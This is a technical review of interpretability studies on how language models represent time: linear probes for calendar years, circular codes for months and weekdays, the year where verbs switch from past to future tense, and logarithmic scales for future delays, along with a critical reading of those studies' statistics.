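Steering gives some evidence that the direction can affect length. Adding it at layer 24 of Llama changed the average length of maths answers from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. But at layer 8, moderate steering towards longer answers made them shorter, and at layer 16, the same steering made 67% of answers reach the length limit. The researchers did not compare the direction with random ones, or remove it to test whether the model normally uses it to end an answer.

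### Long chains of reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model had worked out the whole chain in advance, its early vectors should reveal the answer, the length of the reasoning and some of the steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for all three with a probe called Tele-Lens, which passes a vector through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer to get scores for tokens. For length, the probe uses a separate formula that produces a number.

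The researchers used 12 tasks and two models. One was the ordinary Qwen3 32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on the tasks to reason more briefly and decisively. They expected the trained model to show about as much foresight as such tasks allow.

In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. When the model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of only 51% in both models, compared with 50% for guessing. After the last digit, this rose to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3. In a similar task about paths through a network, the probe could read the answer only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

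On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but these predictions were usually less accurate than the same model's answers with reasoning turned off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of completed reasoning. They also tested skipping the reasoning whenever the early prediction had high confidence. In Qwen3, this skipped it on 16.2% of common-sense questions, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

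The probe could also predict the wording only a short way ahead. In the smaller model, its top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined up to the eighth token, the furthest tested. It declined less on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning repeats the same pattern for each digit. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3 on all tasks, particularly the patterned ones.

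Predictions of reasoning length looked good on Parity, but the length there depends on the number of digits in the prompt, which provides a shortcut. The predictions were poor on the path task, where the length depends on the route between two points and that shortcut fails. Xu and colleagues write that the early vectors "hardly have reliable internal clock for global reasoning length".

This conclusion only partly conflicts with the success of the remaining-length probes. On natural text, the linear probes of Merzouk and colleagues had 52% to 89% of the error that comes from always predicting the median, so their estimates were rough even where they succeeded. Qwen3 32B's reasoning also averaged more than 7,000 tokens, far above the limit of 1,024 in that study. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because the smaller model's short chains were also hard to predict.

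How far ahead a model represents its own output therefore seems to depend on what it is writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion without training probes to predict particular words. They compressed groups of vectors into short codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. When the next token depended mainly on local grammar, the vectors before it shared information mostly with the nearest output, but when a task required looking further ahead, they also contained information about later tokens.

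The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to write, which suggests that early vectors can represent several possible outputs at once. Training a model to predict several tokens at a time extended its horizon only modestly. Comparing values of the measure within a task shows that the horizon changes, but the measure does not give the horizon's length in tokens.

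## How a model represents calendar dates, past and future

A model learns about calendar dates, such as the museum's opening date of June 2030, from its training data. That data mentions some years far more often than others and contains little about future years.

### Years along a line

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of time in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran names of historical figures, titles of artistic works and New York Times headlines through the models without their dates. They then used linear probes to predict each date from the vector for the last token.

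| Probed text | Date to predict | Period | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | Death | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | Publication | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. On the largest model, probes with a hidden layer scored barely higher than linear ones, so a linear direction captures most of what a probe can read. The date estimates are still coarse. If the release dates are spread evenly over their 70 years, an R² of 0.885 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 years. For the headlines, a similarly even spread would make 0.746 correspond to an error of about a year and a half.

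A probe could also score well without any timeline in the model. Suppose the model has separate features for disco, grunge and 1950s westerns, but nothing that orders them. The probe could learn a weight for each feature that matches its typical year, so the order would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves, using countries on a map as an example.

To test this objection, they trained probes without any examples from one century, decade or year, and tested them on the missing block. A probe that had only learned a separate date for each decade would have no date for the missing one. They scored each prediction by the share of other predictions closer to the true date, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the 70B model, leaving out the block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for artistic works and from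 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. This makes the objection less likely to be correct but does not rule it out, because the model could have features for overlapping periods that do not follow decade boundaries.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity follows the date. They held one of these neurons in the 7B model at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). The neuron also affects predictions other than dates. When they switched it off, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits in a year, and most of the others were words in song and album titles.

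*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fitted a curve instead of a single direction to the same 7B model. Steering along the curve for time changed the release years the model gave for famous songs, films and books. As with other steering results, the model may not normally rely on this curve.

### Weekdays and months in a circle

A straight line fits repeating dates poorly because it puts December eleven steps from January. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that days of the week and months of the year lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

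A model can have such a circle without being able to use it. GPT-2 answered only 10 of 144 questions such as "Four months from January is", while Mistral 7B answered 125 and Llama 3 8B answered 143. To find out whether the two better models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that places month number a at the point

(cos(2πa/12), sin(2πa/12))

The researchers then moved the model's vector from one month's point on the circle to another's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The circle alone therefore contains enough information for later layers to identify which month the question is about.

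A model may do calendar arithmetic without using the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to answer questions such as which month comes three months after November. It would add 11 + 3 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The study locates a major part of this work in a single MLP, in layer 18. The researchers could swap the starting month and the number of months separately just before this MLP, and could swap the finished answer just after it.

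Researchers disagree about whether positions between two weekdays on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday in Mistral 7B and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

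They also steered the vector for "Wednesday" in the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing it around the circle of weekdays hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. Pushing it equally hard off the circle, along the difference between late and early hours, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day off the circle rather than in the gaps between weekdays.

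When Gupta and colleagues moved a vector around the circle at constant speed in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. The vectors for weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters, with little between them. This code resembles a per-step coordinate with only seven steps.

The shape in which a model represents dates can also depend on the question. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about three people and asked, for example, which of them was born first. For each candidate shape, they calculated how far apart the dates should be. They then found the three-dimensional projection of the model's vectors that best matched those distances, and measured the mismatch on new examples. The same shapes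 fit best in all five instruction-trained models, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| Information in the text | Question | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Day and month | Who came first? | Circle |
| Day and month | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters |
| A famous event of the twentieth century | Who is the oldest? | Half circle |
| A duration from one day to four years | Whose workshop ends first? | Logarithmic line |
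| A frequency from daily to every six years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line |

Several shapes often scored almost equally well, so the best-scoring shapes in the table are less certain than they look. The durations and frequencies were also already spaced logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that this may have produced the logarithmic lines. A good fit also doesn't mean that a model can use the representation. The 70B model represented famous events along a half circle but answered only 18% of those questions correctly, with three names to choose from.

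There is some evidence that Llama 3.2 3B uses the subspace fitted to days and months. Adding noise to just two dimensions of that subspace lowered the model's accuracy, while adding the same noise to small random subspaces had no detectable effect.

### A reference year near the present

A model needs a sense of the present to represent how near or far a year is, though not to represent a timeline. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for a present in models' similarity judgments. They asked twelve models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how similar two years are on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1,000 years from 1525 to 2524 gave one million pairs for each model. The researchers subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then compared the distances with three formulas.

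The simplest formula treats years as plain numbers on a logarithmic scale:

d_log(i, j) = |log i − log j|

Another, the Levenshtein distance, treats them as strings and counts how many digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other. The formula for a mind with a present in it measures each year from a reference year R:

d_ref(i, j) = |log|R − i| ± log|R − j||

The sign is minus if both years are on the same side of R, and plus if they are on opposite sides.

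When the reference year is 2025, the year 2020 is 5 years away and 2035 is 10 years away. The base-10 logarithms of these gaps are 0.70 and 1. Since the two years lie on opposite sides of 2025, the logarithms add up to a distance of 1.70. The next table compares this pair with two others that are also 15 years apart.

| Years | As numbers | As strings | From the reference year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
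| 1525 and 1540 | 0.0043 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 2005 and 2020 | 0.0032 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 2020 and 2035 | 0.0032 | 2 | 1.70 |

When the prompt described the items as numbers, the plain logarithmic formula matched most models' ratings best. When it described them as years, the reference-year formula had the highest R² in most models, and the pattern was clearer in larger models.

Logarithmic compression may not explain all of this success. The formula adds the logarithms for years on opposite sides of the reference year, which creates a break there. For example, it gives a distance of 2.00 between 2015 and 2035, but only 1.70 between 2015 and 1525. A model that simply rated past and future years as unlike each other would also fit the formula fairly well.

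The choice of 2025 is also open to question. Li and colleagues separately estimated the reference year by finding where a model rates neighbouring years as least alike, since it should distinguish years most finely near the present. They found a relatively clear reference year in only five models.

| Model | Estimated reference year |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2010 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2011 |
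| Qwen2.5 14B | 2012 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 |

The researchers nevertheless set the reference year to 2025 for every model, arguing that other properties of the numbers distort these estimates. This choice greatly affects the distances between nearby years. Moving the reference from 2025 to 2010 puts 2020 and 2035 on the same side of it and reduces the distance between them from 1.70 to 0.40. The ratings therefore support a reference point somewhere in the recent past better than they support 2025 in particular.

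In the ten open models, Li and colleagues searched for neurons that respond much more strongly to digits labelled as a year than to the same digits labelled as a number. These neurons typically made up 0.67% to 1.71% of all MLP neurons and were concentrated in the middle and late layers. In several models, the average activity of the thousand most selective neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose towards the past and the future. The pattern was sharpest in the largest models. In one late layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in activity for past years, but this was the best-fitting layer of many.

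Li and colleagues also trained probes to recover the three distances from the models' vectors. In the Qwen models, the numerical distance was easiest to read in early layers. The distance from the reference year became readable in the middle layers and peaked late, while the numerical distance faded. In the larger Llama models, the two were about equally readable in the final layers. This fits a process in which a model first represents 1874 as a number and later as a year in the past. Li and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons or the probes' directions, so the role of either in the ratings is still unknown.

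### Past and future are not mirror images

The models in this study tended to rate two future years as more alike than two past years. Their neurons' activity also differed between years before and after the reference year.

Li and colleagues found that three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors, also placed future years close together. Models may represent years in the distant future similarly simply because people have written so little about particular ones. Texts document many events that distinguish 1780 from 1830 but hardly any that distinguish 2280 from 2330.

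Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, avoided this problem by setting the current time to a past date. They took timelines from Wikipedia, replaced the names and events with placeholders, and told the model that the current time was, for example, 1905. An event in 1920 then lies in the future, even though the text gives its date. Four models rated how close events were to the current time, across 19,448 pairs in total.

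Ratings were highest at the stated present and declined over the 50 years on either side, gradually towards the past and more steeply towards the future. Lack of information about real future years cannot explain the steeper decline, since the "future" events had already happened.

This asymmetry is compatible with the one in *The Other Mind* because Li and colleagues compared future years with each other, while Zhang and Rayz compared future events with the present. A representation that separates the future sharply from the present but places future years close together would produce both results.

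Beyond 50 years, the models' ratings diverged. Qwen3 30B gave ratings near zero in both directions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much the same with more variation. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini fluctuated widely and sometimes rated remote events as very similar to the present. This divergence between models does not amount to a boundary between the near and distant future, and the averages beyond 50 years probably rest on fewer pairs, since few timelines run much longer. The ratings may also mix distance in time with other kinds of resemblance, because the prompt asked how "close" an event was but labelled the scale from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar".

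### The year in which "was" becomes "will"

Verb tense is a more direct way to find the year a model treats as the present. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2060 there" with "will". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) looks for the first year in the prompt that makes present and future forms together more likely than past forms. Across 13 models without instruction training, that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has training data up to December 2023 and switches at 2022.

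The switch comes from the training texts. For the two OLMo 2 models studied in detail, counting which verb forms accompany which years in the training data gave switching years similar to those of the models. The switch moved to a later year when the second stage of training added newer data.

There will be a first year in which one set of verbs becomes more probable than another even if the probabilities change very gradually, so an intervention gives stronger evidence of a division between past and future. In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that controls the verb's tense and is readable at the year's last token from layer 4 to layer 22. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt with a different year, the verb changed to suit the other prompt's year. They could not find such a direction in a randomly initialised model. The direction separates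 years that take past verbs from years that take future ones, but nothing suggests that it also separates 2030 from 2300.

Asking directly for the current year brings out a different notion of the present. Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards, it always answered 2023. The researchers found no consistent set of layers and tokens behind these answers, and changing one notion of the present left the other almost unchanged.

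Researchers trained a version of the small model with the year in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched tense at the right year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, the model answered 2058, but its verbs switched tense at 2030. Qwen3.5 27B did best among the larger models. It always named the right year and switched tense correctly for 53% of the years.

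A model with the right date in its prompt may therefore correctly calculate that the museum opens in three and a half years, but still write about last year in the future tense. The phrase "the model's present" is ambiguous unless we say how we measured it.

A probe that separated events before the training cutoff from events after it could be detecting familiarity instead of dates, because the later events are also unfamiliar to the model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that material a model has never seen lies at the opposite end of their training-order direction from material it saw last.

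### A date that can be read but is not used

To work out that March 15th and June 22nd are 99 days apart, a model seemingly has to represent both dates. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B to count the days between pairs of dates, and it answered 42% of the questions correctly. A linear probe that places dates on a circle recovered the day of the year from an early layer with an R² of 0.98. But removing the probe's directions from that layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, no more than removing random directions did.

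The researchers then searched the same layer for the directions the answers depend on most. Removing a subspace of just four dimensions reduced accuracy from 42% to zero. The damage was fairly specific to calendar prompts, since the average effect on 240 unrelated prompts was less than a tenth as large.

Later layers process dates partly in steps of a month. Some attention heads match dates about 30 or 61 days apart, much as Haiku's boundary heads match a character count to a line width with a small offset. Switching off the ten strongest of these heads together lowered accuracy by 17 points.

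To compare the directions that the probe reads with the ones that the answers depend on, Fadnavis and colleagues introduced the readout–mediator angle. The readout is the probe's subspace, and the mediator is the subspace through which the calculation passes. One first finds the direction in each subspace that comes closest to the other subspace, and measures the angle between the two. One then repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and averages the angles:

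θ̄ = (1/k) Σ arccos σ_i

Here k is the number of directions in each subspace, and σ_i is the cosine of the angle for pair i. An angle of 0° means the subspaces coincide, and 90° means they are perpendicular.

The measured angle was 88°. That number means little until one knows what chance would give. In a space with many dimensions, two random subspaces are almost perpendicular, with an average angle of about

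arccos √(k/d)

where d is the number of dimensions. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 numbers, so for k = 2 the square root is 0.029 and the angle is 88.3°. The probe's directions were thus no closer to the ones that mattered than random directions would be.

The two searches have different goals, so they can find different directions. Training a probe favours directions from which the date is easy to predict, and these depend on how the vectors vary from text to text. The effect of removing a direction depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Fadnavis and colleagues found the same mismatch in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, they also found it for positions on a number line and for single-digit addition.

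A probe recovered the day of the year from an untrained Pythia 1.4B with an R² of 0.956. Different dates produce different vectors even when the weights are random, and a weighted sum over thousands of numbers can put those vectors in date order. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the calendar, unless an untrained copy scores much lower.

The four-dimensional subspace is also hard to interpret, because the search shows where the calculation can be disrupted, which is not necessarily where the model stores the dates. In the layer where the researchers removed the subspace, the features closest to it respond to forms of "to be", which are part of the question's wording. Removing it may therefore stop the model from recognising a question about duration while leaving the dates intact. A second copy of the dates could also explain why the model can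 do without the probe's directions.

This helps to reconcile the result with the month circle, since a code can easily be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle and averaged out everything else, which tests whether the circle is sufficient to determine the month. Fadnavis and colleagues removed the date directions and left everything else in place, which tests whether those directions are necessary.

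Fadnavis and colleagues point out that a probe's directions can affect the output by another route even when they are perpendicular to the mediator. A large angle therefore doesn't prove that they have no effect, and the angle is informative only alongside an ablation. The mismatch also appears outside language models. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a different kind of network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and found that removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones.

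There is stronger evidence that OLMo 2 uses the tense direction in its computation than that models use the probe directions for death years and headlines, because changing the tense direction changes the verb the model writes.

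## How a model represents the distance of a future event

Phrases such as "next month" and "in a decade" give an event's distance from now without naming a date. Gupta and Shenk studied how models represent that distance, whereas *The Other Mind* measured distances between calendar years.

They conclude that models place future events on a logarithmic scale, with a smooth transition from short to long. There is good evidence that models use some graded code, but weaker evidence that this code represents distance rather than order. The experiments could not have found a boundary between the near and distant future even if the models had one.

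### Delay and duration

A delay is the time until something happens, and a duration is the time it takes. The museum opens in three and a half years, but its opening ceremony may last only ten minutes. The roof repair may start tomorrow and take a year.

Gupta and Shenk use the term "temporal horizon" for both delay and duration. They had a language model write pairs of short-term and long-term sentences about money, health, careers, software and international politics. In the explicit pairs, the two sentences differ only in a time phrase. For example, a household should put money into savings "this afternoon" in one sentence and "in five years" in the other. These phrases mostly indicate a delay, although "over the next generation" also suggests a duration.

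The implicit pairs contain no time words and vary how long an activity takes rather than how far away it is. The household "developing a tax-optimized estate plan" is doing so now, so the activity is long but not delayed. Long activities also tend to be bigger and more complicated than short ones. One of the examples given to the sentence-writing model to imitate contrasts undoing a faulty software release with rebuilding a whole system. A probe could separate such sentences by the size of the task, without any information about time.

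To separate delay from duration, a dataset would need sentences about short tasks in the distant future and long projects that start today, but Gupta and Shenk included neither. They trained separate probes for the explicit and implicit pairs and do not report testing either probe on the other kind of pair. It is therefore unknown whether models represent delay and duration along the same direction.

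Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied durations alone, using 19 values from one second to one year. In the second half of the layers of both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the distances between the vectors for these durations matched differences in the logarithms of the durations better than differences in the durations themselves. But this representation did not carry over from one unit to another, since vectors for equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than vectors for different durations in the same unit.

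Cacioli also asked both models which of two durations was longer, and neither did better than guessing. This may only show that they convert units badly. A planned follow-up would have tested this by giving every duration in seconds, but it was not run.

### Telling short from long

Gupta and Shenk tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 12B. After removing duplicates, they had 7,469 explicit and 6,397 implicit pairs. At every layer, they trained a probe on the last token's vector.

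At the best layer, the probes were about 99% accurate for both kinds of pair. Probes restricted to a small subspace still averaged 86% to 93%, so a few dimensions hold most of the information.

The score on explicit pairs is weak evidence that the model represents time, because nearly all the sentences use one of 13 time phrases, seven short-term and six long-term. A classifier that had memorised the phrases would do about as well. In Gemma, the explicit probe reached its best score at layer 1 of 26, while the implicit probe reached its best more than a third of the way through the network.

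A probe can also find a distinction in a model's vectors that the model's own answers often get wrong. The researchers showed each model three worked examples and asked it to label sentences "short" or "long". On explicit sentences, six models got between 85.8% and 94.8% right. Pythia got only 62.7% right, although a probe on its vectors reached 99.0%. The format of the task may have contributed to Pythia's low score.

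### Distance or only order

A second set of sentences replaces the two classes with ten delays. Each sentence describes someone waiting for an event, as in "The family is eagerly waiting for their child to be born", and ends with a phrase that states the delay.

| Phrase | Days | log₁₀ of days | Step from the previous delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 1 | 0 | |
| next week | 7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
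| next month | 30 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| in six months | 182 | 2.26 | 0.78 |
| next year | 365 | 2.56 | 0.30 |
| in five years | 1,825 | 3.26 | 0.70 |
| in a decade | 3,650 | 3.56 | 0.30 |
| in fifty years | 18,250 | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| in a century | 36,500 | 4.56 | 0.30 |
| in five hundred years | 182,500 | 5.26 | 0.70 |

At each layer, Gupta and Shenk averaged the vectors for each delay over about 500 scenarios. They measured how far each average lay along the probe's direction and fitted the line

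reading = a · log(days) + b

The average R² over layers was above 0.90 in every model, which is good evidence that the models represent delay on a graded scale. The probes were trained only to sort sentences into two classes, and at least six of the ten phrases were not in their training data, yet their outputs still rose with the delay.

The ten delays are a poor test of the stronger claim that the readings track the size of a delay and not just its rank. The logarithms of the delays correlate with their ranks at 0.995, so readings that tracked only rank would fit the logarithmic line with an R² of 0.99.

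The two explanations differ mainly in the last column of the table. A rank code predicts equal steps, while a logarithmic code predicts alternating long and short steps from "next year" onwards. Under the logarithmic code, the step from "next year" to "in five years" should be 2.3 times as long as the step from "in five years" to "in a decade". The paper reports how good each fit is but not the ten readings, so readers cannot check for this pattern.

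The logarithmic line fit better than the rank line on the Akaike criterion, but the difference was too small to be decisive. With ten points and equally simple formulas, that difference corresponds to 30% to 61% more squared error for the rank line. In Llama, where the difference was largest, the logarithmic line leaves about 5% of the variation unexplained and the rank line about 8%.

The logarithmic line fit best in nearly all 234 cases, one for each layer of each model. But neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and every case uses the same ten phrases, so an oddity in one phrase could skew most of the results in the same direction.

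Adding a third formula, a power curve, hardly changes the result. A power curve becomes logarithmic as its exponent approaches zero, which is what happened in these fits. The logarithmic line scores about 2 points better only because the power curve is penalized for its extra parameter.

The wording could also produce part of the scale. Some phrases contain number words, and *Number Representations in LLMs* found that models compress numbers roughly logarithmically, so "five", "fifty" and "five hundred" might already be spaced that way. Other phrases name units, which a model could simply put in order. Some long delays also make the sentence absurd, as when a family eagerly awaits a birth in five hundred years, so the readings might partly reflect how strange a sentence is. Expressing one delay in several ways, such as "in a year", "in 12 months" and "in 52 weeks", would show how much the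 readings depend on the wording.

### Where the line bends

Two other curves fitted the readings better than the straight logarithmic line. One has two straight segments with different slopes. The other is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The table shows how many points better than the line each curve scored on the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters.

| Model | R² of the logarithmic line | Its lead over rank | Lead of the bent line over it | Lead of the S-curve over it |
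|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.923 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.944 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.936 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.954 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 4.8 | 19.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.921 | 3.4 | 19.4 | 7.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.905 | 3.0 | 19.6 | 9.1 |

Both curves fit decisively better than the logarithmic line in every model, by the researchers' own threshold of 6 points. Gupta and Shenk left them out of the final comparison, arguing that they extend the logarithmic line rather than contradict it. That is reasonable for testing whether readings roughly follow a logarithmic scale, but these two curves were the only candidates that could have hinted at a boundary.

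The lead of the bent line and the S-curve is less secure than it looks, because each curve has four parameters and is fitted to only ten data points. Gupta and Shenk do not apply the usual correction for small samples, which would raise the penalty on both curves by 11 points. The bent line would then keep a decisive lead only in Llama, Gemma and Pythia, and the S-curve would not keep one in any model.

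The paper reports that the readings level off slightly at "multi-century" delays in late layers, but it does not give the point where the curve bends or the midpoint of the S-curve. Only one of the ten delays is longer than a century, so any evidence for a bend beyond a century comes from the single phrase "in five hundred years".

The readings may also level off there for less interesting reasons. As with distant calendar years, a model may have been trained on too little text about such delays to tell them apart. The probe's training may contribute too, since it classed both "in five years" and "in fifty years" as long and didn't require the probe to distinguish them. In any case, most people would not place the line between the near and distant future a century away.

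A high R² does not rule out a boundary at shorter delays. Suppose a model's reading rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in delay, and also jumps by two units between "next month" and "in six months". The jump is as large as the effect of a hundredfold increase in delay. A straight logarithmic line would still fit these ten readings with an R² of 0.955 and beat the rank line by 4.8 points. Both figures are almost identical to Llama's. Llama may not have such a jump, but these two statistics cannot rule it out.

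### A crossover in layers, not in time

Gupta and Shenk describe the transition from short to long as "a smooth crossover" in all seven models. At each layer, they subtracted the average reading of the short sentences from that of the long ones, then fitted an S-curve to the growth of this gap through the network. The fit describes how gradually a model builds up the distinction across its layers, but not how gradually near turns into far.

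The fit is unreliable even for layers. In five of the seven models, the estimated midpoint of the transition is beyond the last layer. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the estimate is layer 737.5. The models' vectors also grow 5 to 192 times longer from the first layer to the last, which can widen the gap without any change in how the model represents time.

The distribution of the readings provides a second argument for the crossover. If the short and long sentences formed separate groups, their pooled readings should have two peaks. Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak at every layer. A bimodality coefficient above 0.555 suggests two peaks, but the coefficient never exceeded about 0.23. Gupta and Shenk reconcile the two results by proposing one main peak with a shoulder, because the spread within each class is larger than the gap between the classes.

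Their own figures contradict this. The gap between the two averages was about five times the typical spread within each group (a Cohen's d of around 5). Two equally large bell curves of the same width have separate peaks once d exceeds 2. At a d of 5, a cut halfway between the peaks would sort 99.4% of cases correctly, which agrees with the probes' accuracy, and the bimodality coefficient would be 0.66.

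The low coefficient may be the result of a slip in the calculation. For large samples, the formula is

BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

Kurtosis describes how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) warn that some software returns ordinary kurtosis, so users have to subtract the 3 themselves.

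Gupta and Shenk also report the Binder cumulant, which equals 1 minus a third of the kurtosis. For explicit sentences, it peaked at about 0.55, which implies a kurtosis of about 1.35. If both statistics describe the same readings, the bimodality coefficient should be at least 1/1.35, or 0.74. If they did not subtract 3 from the kurtosis before calculating the coefficient, they would get 1/(1.35 + 3), or 0.23, which is the highest value they report. The readings therefore probably have two clear peaks.

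Two peaks would not reveal a boundary either, because the sentences themselves fall into two groups. The explicit phrases skip from "this week" to "next year", and the implicit activities take less than a week or more than a year. The probes' high accuracy also cannot show where a boundary lies, because a cut at two weeks, three months or eleven months would sort these sentences equally well.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a wider range of times in Qwen3 4B and found ordered clusters from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, the model turns these into a preference between the two options offered. The split between the options need not fall at any fixed point in time.

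### A straight reading from a winding path

The probe measures only one direction, and the averages for the ten delays may also move in others. To describe the averages' whole path, Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through all ten and divided its length by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio, which they call tortuosity, is 1 for a straight line and higher for a path that bends.

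According to the main text, tortuosity (the length of a path divided by the distance between its ends) falls towards 1 in the middle layers, leaving an almost straight time axis. But the values in the appendix, averaged over the early, middle and late thirds of each network, range from 3.25 to 6.18, which means the path is far from straight.

This is consistent with the logarithmic fits, which describe only the readings along one direction. Those readings rise steadily while the full vectors take a much less direct route, just as someone on a spiral staircase gains height steadily while walking in circles. Another measure compares the distances between delays with the distances along the path, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Its average over layers was 0.81 in Gemma but only 0.18 in Qwen3 4B.

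Gupta and Shenk also steered the models from short to long, in a straight line or along the curved path. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and sentence type, the two routes scored within 0.0005 of each other on their measure of how natural a route was. They take this as further evidence that the code is nearly straight. But they judged both routes with a two-class probe at the last layer, which could easily miss differences that do not affect the short–long distinction.

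The steering produced S-shaped curves, and in the deepest layers the probe's output switched from "short" to "long" almost abruptly. A two-class probe converts its reading into a probability with an S-shaped function, so even steering that shifted the reading by equal steps would produce an S-shaped curve. The switch shows where this probe's output changes class, which may not be a boundary in the model itself, especially since the probe was trained on sentences with no time spans between a week and a year.

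### Which parts of the model affect its output

To find out whether the models use this information, Gupta and Shenk copied activity from the long version of a sentence into the short version. They either replaced the whole vector at one layer or changed only its component along a single time direction d:

h̃ = h_short + ((h_long · d) − (h_short · d)) d

The vector d has length 1 and points from the average short vector to the average long one. The researchers then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

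In six of the seven models, copying the single component had a measurable effect. Its share of the full vector's effect shrank in deeper layers in Pythia and Gemma, but the other models had no consistent trend. The paper reports no comparison with a random direction of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to time. The experiments also do not test whether the models use the logarithmic scale, because the logarithmic fits came from the probes' weights rather than from the direction d.

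In Llama, copying the whole vector had an ordinary effect, but copying only the time component changed the output by about a billionth to a hundred-millionth on the researchers' scale, compared with a thousandth to a tenth in the other models. Gupta and Shenk say that Llama may use a different direction for time, or that the experiment may have contained a scaling error. They say the experiment needs to be run again.

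If the result holds up, it would be a striking example of a direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, because Llama had one of the best logarithmic fits. Similarly, removing the calendar-date probe's directions from Gemma 2 2B hardly affected the model's date calculations.

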